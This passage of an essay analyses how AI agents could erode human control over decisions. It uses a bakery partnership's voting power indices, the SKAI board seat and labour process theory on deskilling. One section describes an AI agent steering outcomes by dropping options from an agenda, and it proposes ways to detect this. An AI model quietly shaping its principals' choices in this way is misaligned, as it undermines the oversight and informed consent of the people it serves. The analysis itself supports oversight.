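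These reasons are plausible, but none follows from the pattern of coalitions. A jury that must be unanimous to convict or acquit also has a single minimal coalition, all its jurors, and nobody thinks juries have lost control of their verdicts. It matters who is in the coalition, and even a coalition with no people in it can be temporary. If three bakery partners always follow the same agent, the agent decides alone, but the partners could end this at the next meeting by ignoring it. Whether they still could after ten years depends on their recovery capacity, which Moon and Boudreaux recommend assessing separately.

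The phrase "for all choices" also matters because the bakeries' agent might settle every question about flour and none about property. The metrics therefore need a separate calculation for each kind of decision. A draft law in Delaware would allow something close to the end state within one company. Fasken's *AI in the Boardroom E5* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, describes the proposed type of company, which would have an AI agent as its manager and no directors, executives or employees. The agent could negotiate deals and direct the company's lawsuits on its own. It would not control every choice, because a person or another company would have to provide the capital, state officials would control admission to the scheme, and the AI would have to check its activities against built-in limits. The bill is on hold until the state legislature returns in January 2027.

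### A committee of five

The Banzhaf index turns a pattern of coalitions into a number for each member. As *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) defines it, the index is the share of the other members' possible line-ups in which one member's vote changes the result. Zhang and Grossi (2020), in *Power in Liquid Democracy*, give the formula

B(i) = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [v(C with i) − v(C)]

where n is the number of members and v is 1 for a group that has enough votes to win and 0 for one that doesn't. The sum runs over every group C that the other members could form. The bracket equals 1 only when member i turns a losing group into a winning one.

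For each bakery partner, the other four can vote in 2⁴ = 16 ways. Her vote changes the result only when they split two against two, which happens in 6 of the 16, so her index is 6/16 = 0.375. There are ten minimal coalitions, one for each way of choosing three of the five partners.

Now two of the partners, busy with their shops, start following an AI agent that reads the accounts and recommends how to vote. The agent in effect casts two votes, and the other three partners can vote in eight different combinations. The agent's votes change the result unless those three all vote the same way, so they matter in 6 of the 8 combinations and the agent scores 0.75. Each of the three partners changes the result only when the agent is on one side and the other two are both on the other, which happens in 2 of 8 combinations, so each scores 0.25. If a third partner starts following the agent, it has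 three of the five votes and decides alone.

| Partners who always follow the agent | Minimal coalitions | Of these, without the agent | Index of each other partner | Agent's index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Ten of three members | 10 | 0.375 | – |
| One | Ten of three members | 4 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Two | Three of two members, one of three | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Three | The agent alone | 0 | 0 | 1 |

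Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions when the stakes are high, as in military applications. Five people hold the votes in every row, so a rule that only counted human voters would be satisfied even in the last row. Any such threshold would therefore have to depend on how people actually vote.

The coalitions change before the index does. When the first partner follows the agent, the number of coalitions without the agent falls from ten to four, while the other partners still score 0.375. This may be too early for an alarm, because the others can easily outvote one partner who takes advice. Once two partners follow the agent, only one coalition can defeat it, and that coalition needs all three remaining partners.

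Like the first two, the third partner to follow the agent takes advice that has probably been good so far. But her decision leaves the last two partners, who never delegated anything, with no influence. In a survey of how much each partner relied on AI, the two with no say would be among those who relied on it least.

The index can also rise when people lose their vote. If the partnership took the vote away from two partners, the score of each of the remaining three would rise from 0.375 to 0.5, and so would the average among those who still vote. Anyone using the index to track the first way AI can reduce human control, by leaving fewer people to decide, would have to count the excluded people as zeros.

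### People who could overrule the agent

Few people always follow advice. Suppose three of five partners each follow the agent 60% of the time and otherwise vote as if by tossing a coin, while the other two always vote as if by tossing a coin. Each of those two then has a 24% chance of casting the deciding vote, and the result matches the agent's recommendation 82% of the time. Control therefore declines gradually as reliance grows, although the table shows it falling in steps.

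Followers can also stop following. Zhang and Grossi studied this in liquid democracy, where people either vote themselves or pass their vote to a delegate, who may pass it on again. Under the ordinary index, everyone who has delegated scores zero. Zhang and Grossi object that a delegate's power depends on the people who delegated their votes. In their index, a delegated vote counts towards a coalition only if the coalition includes the person who gave it, the person who finally casts it and everyone in between.

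One example has four people and requires three votes to win. If three of them delegate directly to the fourth, the fourth scores 0.5 and the others score 0.25 each. If they instead delegate in a chain, each passing the votes to the next, the person farthest from the final voter scores zero because the other three already have enough votes to win.

This index changes the last row of the table for the bakery partners. If three of them delegate to an agent that has no vote, the agent scores 0.5 instead of 1, and each of the five partners scores 0.1875. These higher scores for people are more accurate if the followers read each recommendation and would reject a bad one. If they have approved everything for three years and could no longer recognize a bad one, the ordinary index is probably more accurate. As with the benevolent advisor whom a person always obeys, the choice of index depends on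 what people would do in a situation that has not yet come up.

Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI decides on. A falling override rate is hard to interpret by itself, because it could mean that the recommendations have improved or that people have stopped reading them.

### Choosing the options

An agent with no vote and no followers can still determine the result. Suppose the partners could drop the wholesale trade, sell it to a rival or keep it. Two partners rank dropping it first, selling it second and keeping it third. Another two rank selling it first, keeping it second and dropping it third. The fifth can't bear the rival, so she ranks keeping it first, dropping it second and selling it third.

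When the partners vote between two options, dropping the trade beats selling it by three to two, selling beats keeping by four to one, and keeping beats dropping by three to two. An agent that prepares the meeting can therefore get any result by leaving out one option. The partners drop the trade if the agent leaves out keeping, sell it if the agent leaves out dropping, and keep it if the agent leaves out selling. Yet nobody follows the agent, every partner scores 0.375, and all ten minimal coalitions consist of people.

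Boudreaux considers this route the most subtle, because people never learn about the options that the AI excluded. A rule that discards any option with incomplete sales figures could have the same effect, even if the agent isn't scheming. Agenda control is harder when one option would beat every other, because the agent would have to leave out that option, and somebody would probably ask about it.

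To detect agenda control, the partners could write down their own options before they see the agent's list. Boudreaux takes a similar precaution when he uses AI, setting out his ideas before he asks a model anything. The partners could also restore a few discarded options at random and count how often one of them wins. If restored options won regularly, the agent's filtering would be affecting results, whatever the voting records showed.

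According to Birchall (2026), in *Bots in the boardroom*, executives and directors at Lloyds Banking Group reportedly use an AI agent for agenda planning and for analysis before high-level meetings. The agent could therefore influence what the board considers, but this does not show that it has narrowed anyone's choices. AI can also widen them. Birchall describes a director at a company that makes many acquisitions who asks an AI to argue against every deal.

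### Agents that vote alike

The partners might try to protect themselves by using different products. Suppose two of them follow one agent and a third follows a competitor's. If the agents are independent, the first has a 75% chance of deciding the vote, while the second agent and each of the two remaining partners have a 25% chance. But if both products run on the same underlying model and always agree, they control three of the five votes and the remaining partners have no say. Even if the products disagree 10% of the time, each remaining partner has only a 5% chance of deciding the vote, instead of 25%.

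*Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (2015), a study of the German Pirate Party's voting platform, points out that the Banzhaf index assumes independent votes. The main alternative, the Shapley–Shubik index, assumes that members share a common tendency to vote yes or no. For five partners without an agent, it gives each partner 0.2, whereas the Banzhaf index gives 0.375. Neither assumption fits a group in which only some members use the same model, so someone would have to measure how often the agents agree.

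Some coalitions also form more easily than others. *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices* (2026) criticises the standard indices for treating all winning coalitions as equally feasible. When two partners follow the agent, the other three can defeat it only by acting together. If two of those three have not agreed on anything in years, that coalition is unlikely to form, and the agent has something close to a veto.

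Voters in a large electorate could concentrate power in one delegate without coordinating. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) simulated voters who could see which delegates were popular, and delegates who could pass their votes on. Over 15 runs, almost all the voting power ended up with a single delegate. When the simulation hid the delegations, power stayed spread across roughly ten delegates. Transparency, normally a safeguard, caused the concentration here because voters followed the crowd. When delegates could not pass votes on, transparency had a modest effect on the overall distribution of power.

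It is uncertain how far this applies outside a simulation. Zhang and Grossi cite the Pirate Party study as evidence that large imbalances may be limited in practice. However, *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) warns that one capable AI agent could collect delegations from many users, and cites experiments in which people delegated two to three times as often as theory predicted. Limited time constrains an AI agent less than it does a popular human delegate.

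AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* argues that if AI proxies made it easier to choose how to vote, ballots could contain hundreds of items and governments could hold votes more often. Voters would then have a formal say on many questions that officials now settle. But if most proxies ran on two or three models, voters' real influence on each question would depend on how often those models agreed and how often voters departed from the models' advice.

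### Coalitions in real organisations

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, has an AI system, SKAI, with a formal vote on its board. The fund announced in *First in the Region* (2025) that SKAI would be an independent board member. SKAI analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. It took a vacant seat alongside six people, according to Asia-Plus' *Kazakhstan introduces AI network as member of Samruk-Kazyna Board of Directors*.

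If this board decides by simple majority, with one vote per member, every member's Banzhaf index is 0.3125 and there are 35 minimal coalitions of four. Both numbers would be the same if a seventh person held SKAI's seat. With SKAI in it, though, only 15 of the 35 coalitions consist entirely of people, so the composition metric changes but the Banzhaf index does not.

SKAI's vote changes the outcome only when the board's six human members split three against three. Birchall reports that it voted on every item at its first meeting, but that does not show whether its vote decided any of them. An AI tool without a vote could have the same influence. Some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, and if six directors always followed its recommendation in a tie, it would decide the same cases that SKAI's vote does. Kazakhstan's financial regulator says that SKAI's appointment breaches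 national law, and the fund has kept it on the board as a pilot. A ban on AI directors would not stop boards from using a non-voting tool to break ties.

The board does not have the last word on the fund either. The prime minister chairs the board, and the government helps set the investment priorities of the national companies (Smolina, 2026, *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*). On 1 December President Tokayev, who has no seat on the board, called the fund "a symbol of economic inefficiency", and the government now has a month to draw up reform proposals. A calculation limited to the seven board members would leave Tokayev out.

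Outside Kazakhstan, most of AI's influence on boards is informal. *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen, 2026) reports that almost half of listed companies have not yet officially introduced AI into their boards' work. If their directors consult chatbots on their own, the company has no record of whose vote followed which model. *Votiverse* (2026), a design for a voting platform, would trace chains of delegation and send alerts when voting power became concentrated. This works because its users delegate explicitly, whereas a director who privately follows a chatbot's advice makes no formal delegation that the platform could trace.

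Even a complete voting record may not reveal coalitions. If five partners vote unanimously forty times, they may have agreed independently, deferred to the founder or all followed the same agent. The partners could better distinguish these cases by recording their intended votes before the discussion and again before they see the agent's recommendation. Disagreements are especially informative because they show whose support a proposal didn't need.

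No organisation appears to have published RAND's three metrics for its own decisions. In June 2026 Boudreaux said RAND was still developing "agency audits", which governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how a new model might affect human decision-making. A company could begin with a few recurring decisions, such as hiring, large purchases and loans. For each one, it would list whose agreement is necessary, which AI system proposed the options and who usually follows its advice, then update the list every year. Many boards may already have begun similar work. In a survey that Birchall cites, 49% of directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions people should continue to make.

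## Labour process theory and who plans the work

Most decisions in a company never come to a vote. When the bakery partners agree to keep the wholesale trade, somebody still has to decide how many loaves to bake for it, in what order, and when the dough is ready. The baker may decide this, or a manager may decide it in advance and hand the baker a schedule. Labour process theory studies how employers and workers struggle over such decisions. It grew out of *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) by Harry Braverman, an American Marxist who had worked as a coppersmith. The theory's central concern is who plans the work and who only carries it out, which counts of AI use do not measure.

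### Braverman's argument

Braverman starts from the idea that a wage buys labour power, Marx's term for the capacity to work, and not a fixed amount of work. An employer who hires a baker for eight hours, unlike a customer who pays for forty loaves, doesn't know how much bread the money will buy. That depends on the baker's skill and mood, the equipment and the way the shop runs. *Real Subsumption and AI* (Mikamoto, 2026) quotes Braverman's description of what the employer buys as "an undefined quality and quantity".

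The next premise is that employers must therefore control how people work. Even with fixed hours and a ban on chatting, workers who know the job better than their employer still decide how fast it can go. If the baker says the oven needs an hour to heat, the owner can argue only if she knows ovens. Braverman took this point from Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who promoted "scientific management" in the early twentieth century. Taylor estimated that managers had less than a tenth of their workers' knowledge of production. Competition makes the problem urgent because a rival that gets more out of its workers can charge less.

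According to Braverman, employers solve this problem by separating conception from execution. This is possible because people, unlike spiders, can plan a job and leave someone else to carry it out. In Taylor's system, managers collected the workers' knowledge, moved the planning into an office, and used that knowledge to prescribe each step. Most workers received written instructions at least a day ahead on what to do, how to do it and how long to take.

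The separation also saves money. Monthly Review's *Braverman, Monopoly Capital, and AI* traces this part of the argument to Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of calculating machines. If one skilled baker does everything, the owner pays him a skilled wage even for the hours he spends greasing tins. If the owner divides the job, she can pay for each part according to the skill it needs.

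Braverman concludes that workers lose both knowledge and control. A baker who follows a timing card never learns to judge dough by touch, so he can't dispute the card's timings and is easier to replace.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The step from needing control to separating conception from execution is weaker, because an employer might get what she wants without dictating every movement. Most of Braverman's critics began by questioning this step. Whether skills fell on average is a separate, statistical question. Mikamoto, following the sociologist John Bellamy Foster, reads Braverman as predicting polarisation, in which planners gain skill as other workers lose it.

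On either reading, other people gain what the workers lose. A bakery that runs on timing cards may be a worse place to work, but whoever writes the cards can still change the bread at short notice.

### What later writers changed

*Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026) traces how the theory developed after Braverman. Andrew Friedman argued in *Industry and Labour* (1977) that Braverman had mistaken one management strategy for managerial authority itself. Close supervision provokes resistance and wastes workers' ability to deal with unexpected problems. Managers therefore often grant what Friedman called responsible autonomy, which is leeway within limits. A bakery owner might let a trusted baker run the early shift however he likes, provided the bread is on the shelves by seven, but the baker has no say over whether there is an early shift.

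Richard Edwards, in *Contested Terrain* (1979), divided control into directing work, evaluating it and disciplining the people who do it. He described three increasingly formal ways of organising these functions, which developed as firms outgrew what a boss could supervise in person. Under simple control, an owner or foreman gives orders and fires people. Under technical control, machinery such as an assembly line sets the pace. Under bureaucratic control, the firm relies mostly on written rules, job grades and promotion ladders. A survey that asked only whether a supervisor tells people what to do would miss the last two, because someone whose boss never interferes may still have little to decide if machinery or written rules determine how the work is done.

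Michael Burawoy wanted to explain why people often put in more effort than supervision alone could extract. In *Manufacturing Consent* (1979), he described a machine shop where workers treated their piece-rate quotas as a game they called "making out". Beating the quota brought a bonus, recognition and satisfaction. The workers chose how to play, but by playing they accepted the rules, and their effort served the firm. Qin and Cheon see a similar pattern in the badges and rankings on gig-work platforms. When measuring control, a person's sincere report of feeling in charge is therefore weak evidence that they can change anything beyond the game.

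Braverman deliberately left workers' experience out of his analysis. Paul Thompson, another labour process theorist, reports the objection that this neglected how workers' resistance shapes technology. Mikamoto replies that Braverman did list workers' "subjective state" among the things that limit how much work an employer gets from them. That is true, but listing it doesn't explain its effect, which Burawoy's account of work as a game partly explains.

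By the 1990s, labour process theorists had reduced their common ground to four claims, which Qin and Cheon summarise. The workplace is where employers obtain surplus value, the value workers produce beyond their wages. Competition forces employers to keep reorganising production. Employers need some control over how people work. The interests of employers and workers conflict, although employers also depend on workers' initiative and cooperation. Because deskilling is not one of these claims, evidence that AI raised people's skills would not refute the theory in this form, which makes it easier to defend but less useful for prediction.

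### Noble's machine tools

In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble used the case of automatic machine tools in the United States to argue that technology alone does not determine who plans the work. If technology alone did, employers and workers would have little to dispute.

After the Second World War, engineers had two ways to automate the cutting of metal parts. With record-playback, a machinist made one part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, then replayed them to make copies. With numerical control, a programmer in an office turned a drawing into coded instructions, and the machinist loaded them and watched. Record-playback relied on the machinist's skill to program the machine. It worked by the late 1940s, but industry chose numerical control instead. Noble attributed the choice partly to managers' wish to take control from the shop floor, and partly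 to Air Force money and engineers' preference for formal methods.

One objection is that numerical control was better for what the Air Force wanted. Some aircraft parts had complex curves that machinists could hardly cut by hand, so there was no good performance to record. A recording also reproduces the machinist's errors, and a small change to the design can require a new recording. These points explain the choice for aircraft fairly well without appealing to labour control, but they are less convincing for ordinary workshops, which made simpler parts.

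Another objection is that numerical control did not determine who would plan the work. Programs contained mistakes, so factories still needed machinists who could spot and correct them. Later, computerised controls allowed programming at the machine. In 1983, Gert Hartmann and colleagues compared British and West German firms and found that the German firms tended to leave more of the programming to the shop floor. This counts against the simple claim that the design deskilled the machinist, but it supports Noble's broader view that employers had a choice.

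Record-playback might not have protected machinists for long either, because once a factory had a good recording, it needed the machinist only for new parts. A technology can depend on workers' skill at first and still leave them with less to do later.

### When software does the planning

Kirin, a Japanese brewer, has captured its workers' skill in a similar way. According to Mikamoto, training a professional brewer usually takes a decade or more, and skilled workers used to plan production from experience. Kirin interviewed these workers at each factory and built an AI system based on their know-how. Managers now use it to work out ingredients and fermentation times from past records. Nichirei, a frozen-food company, uses AI to assign staff to production, which experts used to do.

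Mikamoto argues that AI goes beyond Taylorism. Taylor's managers had to extract knowledge from workers who might resist, whereas an AI system can collect it as data while people work. The system also takes over part of the managers' planning. In Mikamoto's account, AI thus transfers knowledge to capital without needing management to do it.

The Kirin case only partly supports this. The company had to interview its brewers, who could presumably have withheld a few things. The systems at both companies also predate today's AI agents, and their managers still use the plans rather than just receive them. But the case shows how long recovery might take. If Kirin stopped training brewers and later wanted the skill back, a warning two years before the last brewer retired would come about eight years too late.

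Mikamoto sees AI taking over conception, while Qin and Cheon write that AI increasingly replaces execution in knowledge work. Both can be right, because the same model can plan one person's day and carry out another person's plan. Qin and Cheon cite a study by Holm and Lorenz that separates these uses. In high-skilled jobs, people learned more when they used AI as a source of input. Workers at every skill level had less autonomy when AI gave them orders. A company that recorded only how many employees used AI would count both groups together.

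### From doing the work to supervising it

*Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) examines what happened to people's jobs when large companies adopted generative AI. Armstrong and Shah's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) conducted dozens of interviews between 2023 and 2025 at more than 20 companies in healthcare and life sciences, retail, finance and property, and manufacturing. The group also held seven meetings with a working group of more than 50 companies and other organisations, and used a large survey of workers from late 2023. Google's Digital Future Initiative and the Siegel Family Endowment funded the research.

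Across these companies, people spent less time carrying out tasks and more time supervising them. At Mass General Brigham, a hospital network, an AI tool drafted replies to patients' messages and doctors edited the drafts. An insurer wanted its field staff to review information assembled by AI instead of searching the manuals themselves, as they had before. Armstrong and Shah compare this to the change in machinists' work, from operating a mill by hand to overseeing one that runs a program.

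"Supervisor" here describes only a task, since the doctor who edits drafts has gained no staff or new authority. Armstrong and Shah point out that existing supervisory jobs differ widely. Operators in nuclear power and aerospace have well-paid, interesting work, while people who mind automated equipment in factories often earn less.

The study found no consistent effect on skill. Some tools helped novices do things they had not learned to do. Others required as much expertise as before, or more, because somebody had to recognise a bad draft. Bristol Myers Squibb, a drug company, used AI to help assemble applications for regulatory approval. Armstrong and Shah argue that novices could not safely do this job with the tool because they could not tell whether the output was right.

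Employees, managers and software vendors all made decisions about how companies used AI. Many companies gave employees a general chat tool and let them find their own uses for it. Managers chose the uses for more important tasks. At one insurer, the AI team received more than 300 proposals in 2023, and about thirty became live applications. Some AI features arrived inside software that companies already used, such as Salesforce, so neither the company nor its workers chose whether to adopt them. This last case fits labour process theory badly, because no manager at the company gained the discretion that the workers lost. Over time, the companies tended to buy AI tools from vendors and build fewer of their own, which left them under less pressure to develop expertise.

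Most interviewees were managers, who may be poorly placed to notice when a reviewer stops reading drafts. Agents appeared only near the end of the research. Armstrong and Shah judged that agents were an incremental step from earlier office software that automated routine clicks, and that people still played a critical part in high-stakes tasks. This fairly described these companies up to 2025, but it is a poor guide to companies that delegate as much to agents as OpenAI now does.

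### Is supervising an agent conception or execution?

People who direct agents still seem to do most of the planning. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In a typical session, people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the execution decisions.

Anthropic's categories differ from Braverman's. For Anthropic, planning means deciding what to do, which approach to take and when the job is finished, while execution means deciding which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. Taylor would have moved many of these execution decisions into the planning office too, because his instructions specified how to do a job as well as what to do. An agent that chooses its own methods is therefore more like Friedman's trusted baker, who runs the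 early shift as he likes, than Taylor's labourer.

The person directing an agent faces a problem employers have long had. She must turn a capacity to work into the result she wants, without knowing exactly how the agent will do the work. But unlike Taylor's managers, who had to learn the work before they could plan it, she can give instructions without ever learning the work, or long after forgetting it.

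In The New Atlantis' *Stack Underflow*, a software engineer describes pasting conversations with colleagues into an agent when their technical questions are beyond the engineer. In meetings, the engineer sometimes types a question to the agent as a colleague asks it, to be able to give an intelligent reply. The engineer describes much of the job as being "a stenographer and a puppet", though anyone watching would see a person directing an AI system.

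*Coercion is All You Need?*, an interview study at American technology companies, found that the early use of AI coding tools did not repeat twentieth-century deskilling, because the engineers still knew how to do the work. Newport is more worried in *Be Wary of Digital Deskilling*, where he applies Braverman's argument to a developer who cycles between several agents, prodding each and checking its output. The two views may apply at different times. Engineers who learned to program before agents existed can draw on that knowledge for years, but it is less clear where their successors will get it.

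Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, reports Annie Vella's study of how 158 professional software engineers used AI. The engineers described a shift from creating software to verifying it. Vella calls the new work of directing AI, evaluating its output and correcting it "supervisory engineering work". Any of these tasks could be conception or execution. An engineer who decides what tests a program must pass is helping to decide what the program is for, while one who checks output against someone else's list is carrying out a plan, even if she approves the work of twelve agents.

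Planning can also move up a level. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes people handing whole programming tasks to agents and steering them through goals, context and constraints. *Software-Engineering-as-an-Artifact* (2026) describes an extreme version in which agents run the entire process of making software and people design only the process. Earlier attempts to write down such processes left gaps for people to fill, which gave workers some of their discretion, but agents built on language models can fill the gaps themselves. People in this scenario would still do the conception, since they design the process, but they would control the software only if they could predict how changing the process would change the software.

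Supervision is conception when the supervisor can set the aim or the standard, knows enough to recognise a bad result, and has the authority to reject it. If any of these is missing, supervision is closer to a new kind of execution. A job can move between the two even if its title and the number of instructions the person gives stay the same.

### Discretion and control can move separately

The table below uses the bakeries to set workers' discretion against human control over outcomes.

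| | People can still change the result | Nobody can change the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workers have wide discretion | Bakers choose their own methods, and the owner can change what the shops sell | Bakers direct scheduling agents all day, but a planning system that nobody knows how to alter resets the orders every night |
| Workers have little discretion | Bakers follow timing cards that a manager wrote and can rewrite | Bakers follow the planning system's schedule, and the manager cannot change it either |

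The columns separate cases where at least some people can change the result from cases where no one can. They don't show how many people have that ability, so the left-hand column includes cases where only a tyrant has it.

Braverman's argument concerns a move down the left-hand column. Such a move seems to have happened in British factual television without AI agents. Anderson, Ling and Brophy (2026) recount in *Introduction* that some producers controlled both the conception and the execution of their programmes until a reorganisation reduced their autonomy and gave managers more control. Workers called the result a sausage factory. This can be a serious loss for the producers, and it concentrates power, but people still decide what goes on air. Treating the fall in producers' discretion as a sign that humans were losing control to machines would therefore produce a false alarm.

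A move across the top row is harder to notice. The bakers may make more decisions a day than they used to, and they could report more satisfaction with their say over their work in a survey. The agents' logs would show people constantly giving instructions. The bakers do have discretion over those instructions, but it makes no difference to what the shops sell, so their empowerment over the bread is zero bits.

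In the bottom right-hand cell, a fall in discretion does coincide with a loss of control. But surveying the bakers would not distinguish this case from the one with the timing cards, because in both they follow a schedule they did not write. The manager could tell the two apart only by trying to change the schedule and checking what the ovens produced the next morning. Kirin's place in the table likewise depends on whether its managers can still reject a fermentation plan and devise a workable alternative.

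### What to record, and what the theory misses

Labour process theory suggests recording who sets the aim, method, pace and standard of each recurring task, and who can change each of them. The answer might be the worker, a manager, a written rule or an AI system. Edwards's division of control adds who evaluates and disciplines the worker, and whether a person with authority hears appeals. Unlike a general question about autonomy, these records would distinguish the timing cards from the planning system. However, a company can easily game them by writing a manager's name beside every decision. A useful check would be to ask when that manager last changed something.

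The theory also gives a reason to measure who knows how to do the work. A company could record how many employees can do a task without the AI system, how long it would take to train a replacement, and how many people are in training now. The number of trainees is probably the most useful early warning. Kirin, for example, would run out of new brewers years before its last experienced brewer left. Wages and formal job requirements may change later, after the employer has reorganised the work.

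Burawoy's findings are a reason to record whether employees are pressured to use AI, as well as whether they are permitted to. If a company sets targets for AI use or ranks its staff by it, high voluntary use is weak evidence of what people would choose without that pressure. It would help to know whether employees can decline to use an agent for a task without being penalised.

The theory has more trouble with losses that benefit nobody in particular. It treats control as something that passes between workers and employers, which suggests that when workers lose it, management gains it. Mikamoto recognises that managers can lose their planning role too, but concludes that capital then has more of a monopoly on conception. But capital cannot rewrite a brewing plan; a person has to do that, or at least be able to hire someone who can. The owners might still sell the company, change vendors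 or shut the system down. These are real forms of control, but they are much cruder than the control the brewers had, and may be too costly to be a realistic threat.

A company can also lose control to a supplier while relations between its managers and workers stay the same. If an update to purchased software changes how a bank screens loan applications, the bank's staff and executives may be equally unable to reverse the change. Qin and Cheon acknowledge that labour process theory has concentrated on the workplace and neglected markets and life outside work, and they urge researchers to study supply chains and contracts as well. Even with that extension, the theory is mainly about people at work, whereas much of the gradual disempowerment argument concerns voters and citizens.

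Looking for deskilling also misses work that people never did. If a company has agents run a new service from the first day, no employee loses any skill or discretion. The company's records would therefore show no deskilling, even if nobody there had ever known how to run the service.

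## What the history of deskilling shows

When people stop doing work they once did themselves, any loss of skill should leave evidence. Sociologists and historians have looked for such evidence since the 1970s, but for a long time they disagreed about whether work in rich countries had become more or less skilled, partly because they meant different things by "skill".

### Two dimensions of skill

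In *Deciphering Prometheus*, a review of earlier research, Spenner (1983) called for measuring two dimensions of skill directly. Substantive complexity is how demanding the work is, which depends on the level and range of its mental, social and manual tasks and on how much the worker has to combine them. Autonomy-control is the worker's discretion over what to do, how to do it and how fast.

Complex jobs usually give workers more control over their work, because often only the person on the spot knows enough to make good decisions. Fraser's *Deskilling* cites correlations of 0.5 to 0.7 between complexity and control in earlier studies. But even a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of the variation in one unexplained by the other.

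A baker who joins a large chain may have to learn a computerised oven, allergen law and a stock-control program, while head office sets the recipes, the timings and the number of loaves. Her job has become harder to learn, but she decides less. A night watchman, by contrast, can choose the order in which he checks the doors, though nothing in his job takes more than a day to learn.

Autonomy and complexity can also move in opposite directions across a whole economy. Spenner found signs that autonomy had been falling in the United States while complexity rose, and Fraser reports that British surveys up to 2001 gave firmer evidence of the same pattern. In Fraser's own Australian data on 80 industries, schools and hospitals rank more than 60 places lower on autonomy than on how fully the work uses and stretches people's skills.

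Adler (2004) argues in *Skill Trends Under Capitalism and the Socialisation of Production* that autonomy is the wrong measure, because workers lose it whenever their jobs become more interdependent, even if that interdependence is collaborative rather than coercive. One of Adler's cases is NUMMI, a Californian car plant that General Motors and Toyota owned jointly. Everyone there followed a standard procedure for each job, so individuals had little leeway. But the workers timed the jobs and wrote the procedures themselves, and they could stop production when something went wrong. New employees received more than 250 hours of training in their first six months, compared with 42 at a typical large American car maker.

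Adler's evidence comes mostly from interviews with workers at one plant, NUMMI, where managers sometimes put profit ahead of safety. The case still matters for measuring control because a survey of individual discretion would have scored these workers low, even though as a group they had more influence over the cars than under the plant's previous management.

### Shoes made by hand and by machine

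Some of the best evidence of deskilling comes from a survey that the US Congress ordered in the early 1890s to find out how much more machines could produce than hand labour. The Department of Labor published the results in 1899 as the Hand and Machine Labor study. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2023), in *De-skilling*, used them to study how skill had changed.

The department's agents covered 672 precisely described products, such as 100 pairs of men's medium-grade calf lace shoes. For each product they listed every operation, who performed it and how long it took, once for a modern factory and once for a workshop using old-fashioned methods. The department's staff then matched the operations, pairing, for example, cutting out sock linings in the workshop with the same task in the factory. Atack and colleagues kept 4,398 of these matches, from 550 manufactured products.

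The agents had recorded job titles but not skill. Atack and colleagues matched 1,703 different titles to the 1950 census occupation codes and sorted them into white-collar workers, skilled craft workers, semi-skilled operatives and common labourers. They counted a craft as skilled if it required judgement, dexterity and either long training or an apprenticeship. They counted an operation as deskilled if operatives and labourers did a larger share of it in the factory than in the workshop.

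By this standard, 36% of the operations lost skill. Skilled workers' average share of the time spent on an operation fell from 44% in the workshops to 13% in the factories. When an operation lost skill, an operative usually took over all of it from a craft worker.

Atack and colleagues wanted to estimate how much of this was due to powered machinery, but factory owners chose where to install it, and the operations they chose may have differed from the rest in other ways. Without looking at the survey, an expert in the history of technology sorted the verbs describing the hand operations by whether the work could have been mechanised in the nineteenth century. The expert classed "cutting" and "sewing" as work that could have been, and "making" and "overseeing" as work that could not. This gave a reason for mechanisation that did not depend on any owner's decision.

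On this basis, powered machinery raised the chance that an operation lost skill by about 10 percentage points. About 55% of the factory operations used such machinery, so it accounts for 5.6 points (0.101 × 0.553) of the 35.7% of operations that lost skill, or about 16% of the total. Atack and colleagues had put this share at 7 to 15% in a working paper, and the published estimate without the correction for owners' choices is still 7%.

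Division of labour accounts for far more. The average workshop worker performed 49% of the operations that went into a product, while the average factory worker performed 9%. This difference accounts for about 45% of the deskilling, and in the same calculation the share for machinery falls to 8%. Atack and colleagues do not claim that the 45% is a causal effect because, for division of labour, they had no equivalent of the list of verbs. But a simpler comparison supports their reading. Almost half of the factory operations used no powered machinery, and in those operations the craft workers' share of the time still fell from 42% to 18%.

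Counts of steam engines would therefore have been a poor guide to where craft skill was disappearing. Counts of AI use could mislead in the same way if much of the loss comes from firms reorganising their work around agents. An employee who never opens the agent could still go from handling a whole insurance claim to checking one field of it.

The survey probably overstates deskilling across manufacturing as a whole, because its designers compared the most advanced factories with the most primitive workshops. It also leaves out nearly all white-collar work, so if a shoemaker's judgement moved to a planning office, the figures include the shoemaker's loss but not the planner's gain. Job titles do not separate Spenner's two dimensions either, because the title "machine hand" does not show whether the work had become simpler, the worker had less say, or both.

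### Evidence that work became more skilled

Over the whole economy and a longer period, however, Adler finds that almost all studies using independent measures of skill conclude that American work became modestly more skilled. Between 1900 and 2000, the share of the US workforce who were farmers or farm labourers fell from 38% to 4%, while the share in professional or technical jobs rose from 4% to 16%. The share of 17-year-olds who had finished high school rose from 6% to over 80% during the century.

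Braverman anticipated this kind of evidence and rejected it. He argued that the statistics ignored farm labourers' skills, that the census called factory operatives semi-skilled merely because they worked with machines, and that schools kept unemployed young people off the streets. Adler grants that these objections have some force but doubts that they could reverse the overall trend. Educated workers went on earning more even as their numbers grew, which suggests that employers had a use for what they had learned.

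More direct evidence comes from surveys that asked workers what their own jobs required. Handel (2000), in *Trends In Direct Measures Of Job Skill Requirements*, analysed American surveys from 1969 to 1985. In 1969, a quarter of workers over 25 said their job needed no more than eight years of schooling. That share then fell substantially, and required education rose slowly within most broad occupational groups, including factory operatives. Handel found no sign of polarisation.

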